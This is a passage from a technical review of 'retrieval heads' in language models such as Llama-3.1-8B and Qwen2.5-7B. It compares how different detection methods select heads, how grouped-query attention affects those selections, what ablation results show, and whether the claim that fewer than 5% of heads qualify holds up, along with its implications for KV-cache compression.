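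Choosing local heads separately for each token allowed about 90% of heads on average to be restricted with little loss on RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks, compared with about 70% when the same heads were always restricted. However, the rule for choosing them is based only on how far away a head attends, not on whether it retrieves anything.

### Query heads and KV groups

In a model with grouped-query attention, two methods can select different query heads that share the same keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has four query heads per KV head, so heads 20 to 23 of a layer form one group and heads 28 to 31 another. In layer 14, Tran and colleagues' QRscore list includes heads 22 and 29, and their CoRe list includes heads 20 and 31. None of these four heads is on both lists, but both lists include heads from the same two groups.

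Counting groups instead of query heads raises the agreement between QRscore and CoRe from three of eight to five of eight. The copy-score list still shares one group with QRscore and none with CoRe. In Mistral-7B, the eight copy-score heads fall into only four groups, one of which has all four of its query heads on the list. Two of the four groups also appear on the CoRe list.

Bayram's results suggest that heads in the same group tend to qualify together. The 51 heads that the argmax proxy selected in Llama-3.1-8B lie in 35 groups, and the 58 it selected in Qwen2.5-7B lie in 27. In each model, the same number of random heads would occupy about 47 groups. Bayram describes the heads as spread across groups, not clustered, because only one group in each model consists entirely of selected heads. Whole groups therefore don't qualify automatically, but the selected heads are still more clustered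 than chance would predict. The concentration of retrieval heads in certain layers probably explains part of this clustering.

Methods can also disagree because they score groups differently. If the four query heads in one group score 0.9, 0, 0 and 0, and all four in another score 0.3, a method that averages the scores, like the effective-rank method, would pick the second group (0.30 against 0.23). RazorAttention would pick the first, because it keeps the full cache for a group if any of its heads qualifies. A learned gate instead measures the effect of restricting the whole group at once.

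### Why different lists can both break retrieval

Bayram selected half of the retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B with each detector and zeroed the dimensions in those heads that RoPE rotates most slowly. The two lists had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.14, but accuracy fell by 92.5 percentage points with the argmax list and by 100 points with the copy-score list. If disabling the heads on one list removes retrieval, that therefore doesn't show that the list is complete or that another list is wrong.

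One explanation is that some heads find the passage and others then copy from it. Disabling either kind would prevent an answer, even if the two lists shared no heads. The layers in Tran and colleagues' lists are consistent with this. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top CoRe heads are in layers 8 to 14 and the top QRscore heads are in layers 13 to 20, while the copy-score heads are spread from layer 5 to layer 27.

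Another explanation is that the model has a large pool of useful heads and needs most of them. Suppose that 128 heads help and the model answers correctly as long as 100 of them work. Disabling any 32 of the 128 leaves 96, so the model fails. Two lists of 32 useful heads could share 8 heads, or none, and disabling either list would break retrieval. A random list of 32 from all 1,024 heads, the usual control, would include only about four useful ones. Disabling it would leave 124, so retrieval would still work.

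In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the top 32 QRscore heads hurt performance much more than disabling the top 32 copy-score heads, so the two lists are not interchangeable. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between the lists was clear with 16 heads disabled but smaller with 32. Disabling too many heads can hide real differences between lists, since accuracy cannot fall below zero.

It is also possible that the few heads on both lists account for most of the retrieval. At a Jaccard overlap of 0.14, two lists of 31 share about eight heads, and disabling those alone could be enough to break retrieval. This would fit Park and colleagues' results, in which the heads on both lists mattered most consistently.

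Researchers could distinguish these explanations by disabling different sets of heads. They could first disable only the heads on both lists, then only the heads unique to each. If the common heads are responsible for retrieval, the first ablation would cause nearly all of the damage. To test whether the heads work in sequence, researchers could disable those that seem to find the passage and check whether the copying heads still attend to it. If the heads work as a pool, the remaining ones would still attend to the right place, but there would be too few of them.

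Lists can also differ because one method tests heads together and another tests them one at a time. In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS selects first-layer heads that patching does not. One reason Gema and colleagues give is that other heads may compensate for the loss of any single one.

That argument works for ablation but not very well for patching. In a run without the needle, the other heads have nothing to retrieve and cannot compensate, so patching should still show an effect for a head that duplicates their work. Patching is more likely to miss a head whose output helps only in combination with another head's, because the run lacks that other output.

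### Naming a model's retrieval heads

The evidence doesn't support a single list of a model's retrieval heads, because the list depends on the score, the test and the cut-off. A statement such as "head 1 of layer 16 is a retrieval head in Llama-3.1-8B" is incomplete without them. This head is a fairly safe example of a retrieval head, because it is in the top eight by both copy score and QRscore. No head in that model is in the top eight by copy score, QRscore and CoRe, and only head 0 of layer 18 is in the top eight by all three in Mistral-7B.

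Claims about retrieval heads as a group can be more reliable than claims about individual heads. Bayram found that retrieval heads have smaller query weights than other heads in Qwen2.5-7B and larger ones in OLMo-2-7B. Both results held with either detector, even though the two detectors' lists of heads differed. Researchers can check other claims about the group by repeating the analysis with heads from a second method.

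The right way to combine lists of heads depends on whether it is worse to include a wrong head or to miss a real one. A researcher studying how a retrieval head works should start with heads that several methods select, such as the 32 in the top 64 by both copy score and QRscore in Llama-3.1-8B. For a developer shrinking the KV cache, missing a head is worse, so they could keep full attention for all 96 heads on either list. Gema and colleagues also recommend combining several detectors for compression, because LOCOS alone might lead a developer to discard keys and values in the middle layers that other methods mark as important. They did not test a combined list.

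## Whether fewer than 5% of heads qualify

Wu and colleagues state in their abstract that less than 5% of attention heads are retrieval heads. Whether that figure holds depends on the copy score a head needs to qualify, the model, and which heads are counted in the total. Changing the test or the cut-off changes both how many heads qualify and which ones.

### What the 5% refers to

Wu and colleagues report in a figure caption that fewer than 5% of heads have a copy score above 0.5. In the text, they define a retrieval head as one that scores above 0.1, and report that about 3% to 6% of heads qualify, depending on the model. By that definition, the share is slightly above 5% in at least one of their models.

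At a cut-off of 0.5, far fewer than 5% of heads qualify. In Llama-2-7B-80K, the fourth-ranked head scores 0.62 and the tenth scores 0.40, so between four and nine of the 1,024 heads, or less than 1%, score above 0.5.

Most of the other heads copy little or nothing. Between 45% and 73% of heads score exactly zero, and another 25% to 52% score between 0 and 0.1. If the definition included every head that copied at least one needle token during the 600 tests, roughly 27% to 55% of heads would qualify.

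Wu and colleagues give no particular reason for choosing 0.1 over 0.05 or 0.2.

### One model at several cut-offs

Several groups have computed copy scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shows how much the cut-off matters when the model stays the same.

| Copy score | Heads | Share of 1,024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 4 | 0.4% | Singha Roy and colleagues |
| Above 0.1 | 42 | 4.1% | Singha Roy and colleagues |
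| Above 0.1 | 40 | 3.9% | Ma and Okazaki |
| At least 0.01 | 134 (average of five languages) | 13% | Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* |
| Above 0 | 340 | 33% | Singha Roy and colleagues |

The two counts at 0.1 are reassuringly close. Both groups started from Wu and colleagues' code and used inputs of up to 5,000 tokens.

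But Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that the count also depends on how the original code inserts the needle. Along with the needle, the code inserts a special token that normally marks the start of a text. When they removed this token, the number of heads scoring above 0.1 fell from 42 to 34, and the number above 0.5 fell from four to two. They use 0.5 as their cut-off, so by their definition this model has only two retrieval heads.

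They suggest that some heads had been retrieving the marker instead of the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because a head gets credit only for attending to the token that the model then writes, and the model doesn't write the marker in its answer. Their other suggestion, that the marker may make the needle easier for heads to find, fits the scoring rule better. Ordinary documents have no such marker before the relevant sentence, so 34 may be the more realistic count.

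Patel and colleagues ran needle tests in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. They used a cut-off of 0.01 and attributed it to Wu and colleagues, who used 0.1. A head can score 0.01 by copying one token of a ten-token needle in one of ten tests.

At this cut-off, 183 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 18% of the total, qualified in at least one language, but only 84 qualified in all five. The average per language was 134, calculated from the paper's breakdown of how many heads qualified in one, two, three, four or five languages. The difference between 183 and about 40 is therefore due mostly to the lower cut-off and partly to combining languages. The combined counts for two other models are higher, at 203 of 784 heads (26%) in Qwen2.5-7B and 212 of 1,024 (21%) in Phi-3.5.

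### Other models

Bayram also uses a cut-off of 0.1, but applies it to the argmax proxy, which requires a head's top attention to fall on the needle and doesn't check for copying. The table shows the range over three random seeds, except for Mistral-7B, whose range covers runs with different input lengths.

| Model | Heads above 0.1 | Total heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33–42 | 1,024 | 3.2–4.1% |
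| Llama-3.1-8B | 47–50 | 1,024 | 4.6–4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58–63 | 784 | 7.4–8.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 81–87 | 1,024 | 7.9–8.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 96–98 | 1,024 | 9.4–9.6% |

Of the five models, only the two Llama models stay below 5%. The looser test may partly explain the higher shares in the other three. In Llama-3.1-8B, it selects about a fifth more heads than the copy score does, which would not be enough to explain a share of 8% or 9%. But the two tests may differ more in other models, and Bayram does not report how many heads have a copy score above 0.1 in Qwen, OLMo or Mistral.

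Bayram also varied the cut-off between 0.05 and 0.3 to check a finding about the heads' query weights. The finding held throughout the range, but the paper doesn't report how many heads qualified at each cut-off, so this check provides no evidence about the 5% figure.

Ma and Okazaki used the copy score on newer models, but with different cut-offs. They tried 0.05 and 0.1 in each model and kept whichever gave better results after training, which was 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.05 for Qwen3-8B and two versions of Olmo-3-7B. In Qwen3-8B, 79 of 1,152 heads (6.9%) qualified, and across all four models the share ranged from 4% to 10%.

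The lower cut-off makes these shares hard to compare with the original claim. Some of the 79 heads in Qwen3-8B score between 0.05 and 0.1, but their number is unknown, so the model's share could be above or below 5% at the original cut-off. The choice of 0.05 was also based on small differences. In a preliminary test with inputs of 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 40.62 before training, 41.82 after training with a cut-off of 0.05, and 40.78 after training with 0.1. Each result comes from a single training run.

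### The OLMo-2 checkpoints

The largest count of retrieval heads comes from Bayram's analysis of how they develop during training. Bayram ran the detector on 45 copies of OLMo-2-7B that its developers had released from different stages of training. The number of retrieval heads stayed at around 100 until the model had trained on about 2 trillion tokens, then rose abruptly to between 300 and 449, or 29% to 44% of all heads. Yet the same detector finds only 81 to 95 retrieval heads in the released model.

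The paper doesn't explain this difference, and the known sources of variation are much too small to account for it. Changing the random seed or the input lengths moved the released model's count by about ten heads, and using 16-bit instead of 8-bit weights increased it from 87 to 90.

Later training may have greatly reduced the number of retrieval heads. The 45 checkpoints all come from the first stage of training, and the released model went through another stage afterward. But losing more than 200 heads would be surprising, since Wu and colleagues found that further training mostly leaves retrieval heads in place.

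The test may also have differed. Bayram describes the procedure as the same but doesn't list the input lengths or the number of samples for the checkpoints. With fewer than ten samples, a single hit would put a head above 0.1, so chance hits could add many heads to the count. One checkpoint midway through the later period had only 112 retrieval heads, while its neighbors had 300 to 400. A model is unlikely to lose most of its retrieval heads and then regain them, so this dip suggests the measurement was unstable.

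Running the detector with the same samples on the last first-stage checkpoint and the released model would settle the question. Until someone does this, the checkpoint counts are weak evidence that a third of a model's heads can be retrieval heads.

### Fewer heads and different totals

A percentage can also change because the total number of heads changes. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* shows this with 0.6-billion-parameter models that differ mainly in the number and width of their attention heads. One version has many narrow heads, and the others have fewer, wider ones. The researchers trained each version on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens, then on another 8 billion in sequences of 262,144. They counted heads with a copy score of at least 0.1 before and after the long-context training, averaging over three runs.

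| Dimensions per head | Full-attention heads | Retrieval heads, before and after | Share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 4.0 and 7.0 | 4.2% and 7.3% |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 and 8.3 | 17% and 17% |
| 512 | 24 | 5.0 and 6.3 | 21% and 26% |

The share of heads that qualify as retrieval heads is over three times as large with the widest heads as with the narrowest. In a model with only 24 heads, each head is 4.2% of the total, so two retrieval heads would exceed 5%.

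In the version with narrow heads, long-context training increased the share from 4.2% to 7.3%. All the heads that qualified before training still qualified afterward, along with some new ones. This supports Wu and colleagues' finding that retrieval heads persist, but it also means that the share can cross 5% without any head dropping out. The increase varied a lot between runs, with one going from three qualifying heads to nine and another from five to six.

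The average also reached 7.0 when the researchers kept the heads' query, key, value and output matrices fixed during the long-context training. A head's copy score therefore depends partly on the rest of the model. A head can pass the cut-off with little change to its own matrices if other layers supply it with more useful vectors.

All these percentages exclude the heads that can attend only to the latest 512 tokens. Each version has 72 of them, in 18 of its 24 layers. Including them would lower the shares after training to 4.2%, 6.9% and 6.6%. Excluding them makes sense for studying which heads find distant information, since they can't do so. But a fair comparison with Llama-3.1-8B would include them. That model has full attention in every layer, and its total counts many heads that could attend to distant tokens but attend mostly to nearby ones.

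For the Gemma 3 models, *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* considers only heads with full attention, but it seems to select a number equal to 5% of all heads. For Gemma-3-12B, this gives 39 heads. Only one layer in six has full attention, so these 39 are about 30% of the heads that could have been selected.

### Budgets are not counts

*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* selects the top 5% of heads, partly because this matches the share that Wu and colleagues reported. This method yields 5% however many heads qualify, so the resulting list isn't independent evidence that about 5% of heads are retrieval heads.

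Fixing the size of a list also hides changes in which heads are on it. When the researchers increased the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the top-5% lists at the two lengths shared only 71% of their heads for text needles and 60% for images.

The abstract also reports that masking the top 5% of heads reduced scores on two sets of questions about long documents by 42.5 and 62.3 percentage points. According to the section on that experiment, however, the researchers masked every head in the top 5% for at least one of four retrieval tasks. This was more than 5% of the model's heads unless the top 5% was identical for all four tasks.

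The percentages in work on memory savings, including RazorAttention's 15% and DuoAttention's 25% and 50%, are also budgets. They don't contradict Wu and colleagues' figure, because a head can need distant tokens without copying them, and a careful developer will keep some heads that may turn out to be unnecessary.

The effect of changing a budget is more informative than the budget itself. In RazorAttention's needle tests, for example, a 5% budget for induction heads was clearly too small, although fewer heads might have been enough if they had been ranked better.

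### From query heads to KV heads

Nearly all the counts above refer to query heads, but memory savings depend on how many KV heads those query heads use. Suppose a share p of query heads qualifies, with each head equally likely to do so regardless of the others, and g query heads share each KV head. The share of KV heads that serve at least one retrieval head is then

1 − (1 − p)^g

If p is 5%, this gives 5% when each query head has its own KV head, 19% when four query heads share one, and 34% when eight do.

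Real retrieval heads cluster somewhat, so they occupy fewer groups than they would if spread out. The table shows Bayram's group counts for two models as shares of all KV heads.

| Model | Query heads selected | KV heads they use | If scattered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51 of 1,024 (5.0%) | 35 of 256 (13.7%) | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 of 784 (7.4%) | 27 of 112 (24.1%) | 42% |

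Keeping full caches for 35 of the 256 KV heads in Llama-3.1-8B can shrink the cache at most about sevenfold. In Qwen2.5-7B, the limit is about fourfold. Both limits ignore the small caches that the other heads still need. A developer who mistook 5% of query heads for 5% of memory would expect a reduction of about twentyfold in Llama-3.1-8B.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) count KV heads directly in *RedKnot*, a system for running language models that reuses stored keys and values when the same document appears in different prompts. The system separates "global" heads, which are sensitive to the text before the document, from "local" heads, which are hardly affected by it. In needle tests on five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-397B, 3.2% to 16.6% of KV heads were global. The 13.7% for Llama-3.1-8B falls within this range, but the match means little because sensitivity to earlier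 text is not the same as retrieving a needle.

### Summaries without a cut-off

Averaging the copy scores of all heads requires no cut-off. A head's copy score is the share of needle tokens it copies, so the average over all heads is also the share of heads that copy a typical needle token. Ma and Okazaki report an average of 0.017 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.020 for Qwen3-8B. Multiplying these averages by the number of heads in each model gives about 17 heads copying a typical needle token in Llama and 23 in Qwen.

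Lin and colleagues used a different needle and got similar token-by-token counts of 13 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 20 in Qwen3-8B. Both sets of results suggest that only 1% to 2% of heads copy at any one moment. This share is more stable than the number of heads scoring above 0.1, but it measures something different, since different heads may copy different tokens.

The average also can't show how evenly the heads share the work. Seventeen heads that copy every token would give the same average as 170 heads that each copy a tenth of them. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* measures this by asking how many of the highest-scoring heads it takes to reach half of the total score. With N heads in order of score, from s₁ down to s_N,

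ρ = (smallest k for which s₁ + … + s_k is at least half of the total) / N

Suppose ten heads have scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The total is 2.0, and the top two heads account for half of it, so ρ is 20%. If all ten had the same score, ρ would be 50%.

The researchers applied this to six models that process text and images. They scored heads with QRscore, corrected for attention that doesn't depend on the question, and counted negative scores as zero. Across the models and four retrieval tasks, 4.4% to 10.2% of heads accounted for half of the total score.

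Retrieval attention is therefore concentrated, but less than the paper's introduction suggests when it attributes the "vast majority" of the score to a very small fraction of heads. At the lower end of the range, the other half of the score is spread over more than 95% of heads. The 50% cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary. In the example with ten heads, two heads reach half of the total, but reaching 80% would take five.

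Another approach is to mask heads from the highest score down until the model's performance collapses. Ma and Okazaki did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of math problems, to decide how many heads to mask when generating training data. Accuracy was 0.53 with no heads masked. It fell noticeably but did not collapse with the top 30 to 50 heads masked, and dropped below 0.1 with more than 60 masked, or about 6% of the total.

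This is weak evidence for a figure near 5%, because math problems are short and don't require the model to find anything far back in its input. Masking too many heads also made the model repeat itself incoherently, and the researchers don't show what happens when the same number of random heads is masked. The sweep was a reasonable way to choose a training setting, but it may have measured general damage to the model rather than the number of retrieval heads.

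The share of heads that must be masked before retrieval collapses also depends on the task and on how the heads are ranked. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the top 1% of heads, ranked by attention to the evidence, left much of the model's retrieval ability intact, while masking 5% caused severe failures. In re-ranking tests by Tran and colleagues, accuracy peaked within the top ten heads, which would suggest that only about 1% of heads qualify.

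Even with a perfect ranking and a pure retrieval task, the number of heads masked when performance collapses would not equal the number of retrieval heads. In the earlier example, the model needs 100 of its 128 useful heads, so its performance would collapse with less than 3% of all heads masked, although 12.5% take part in retrieval.
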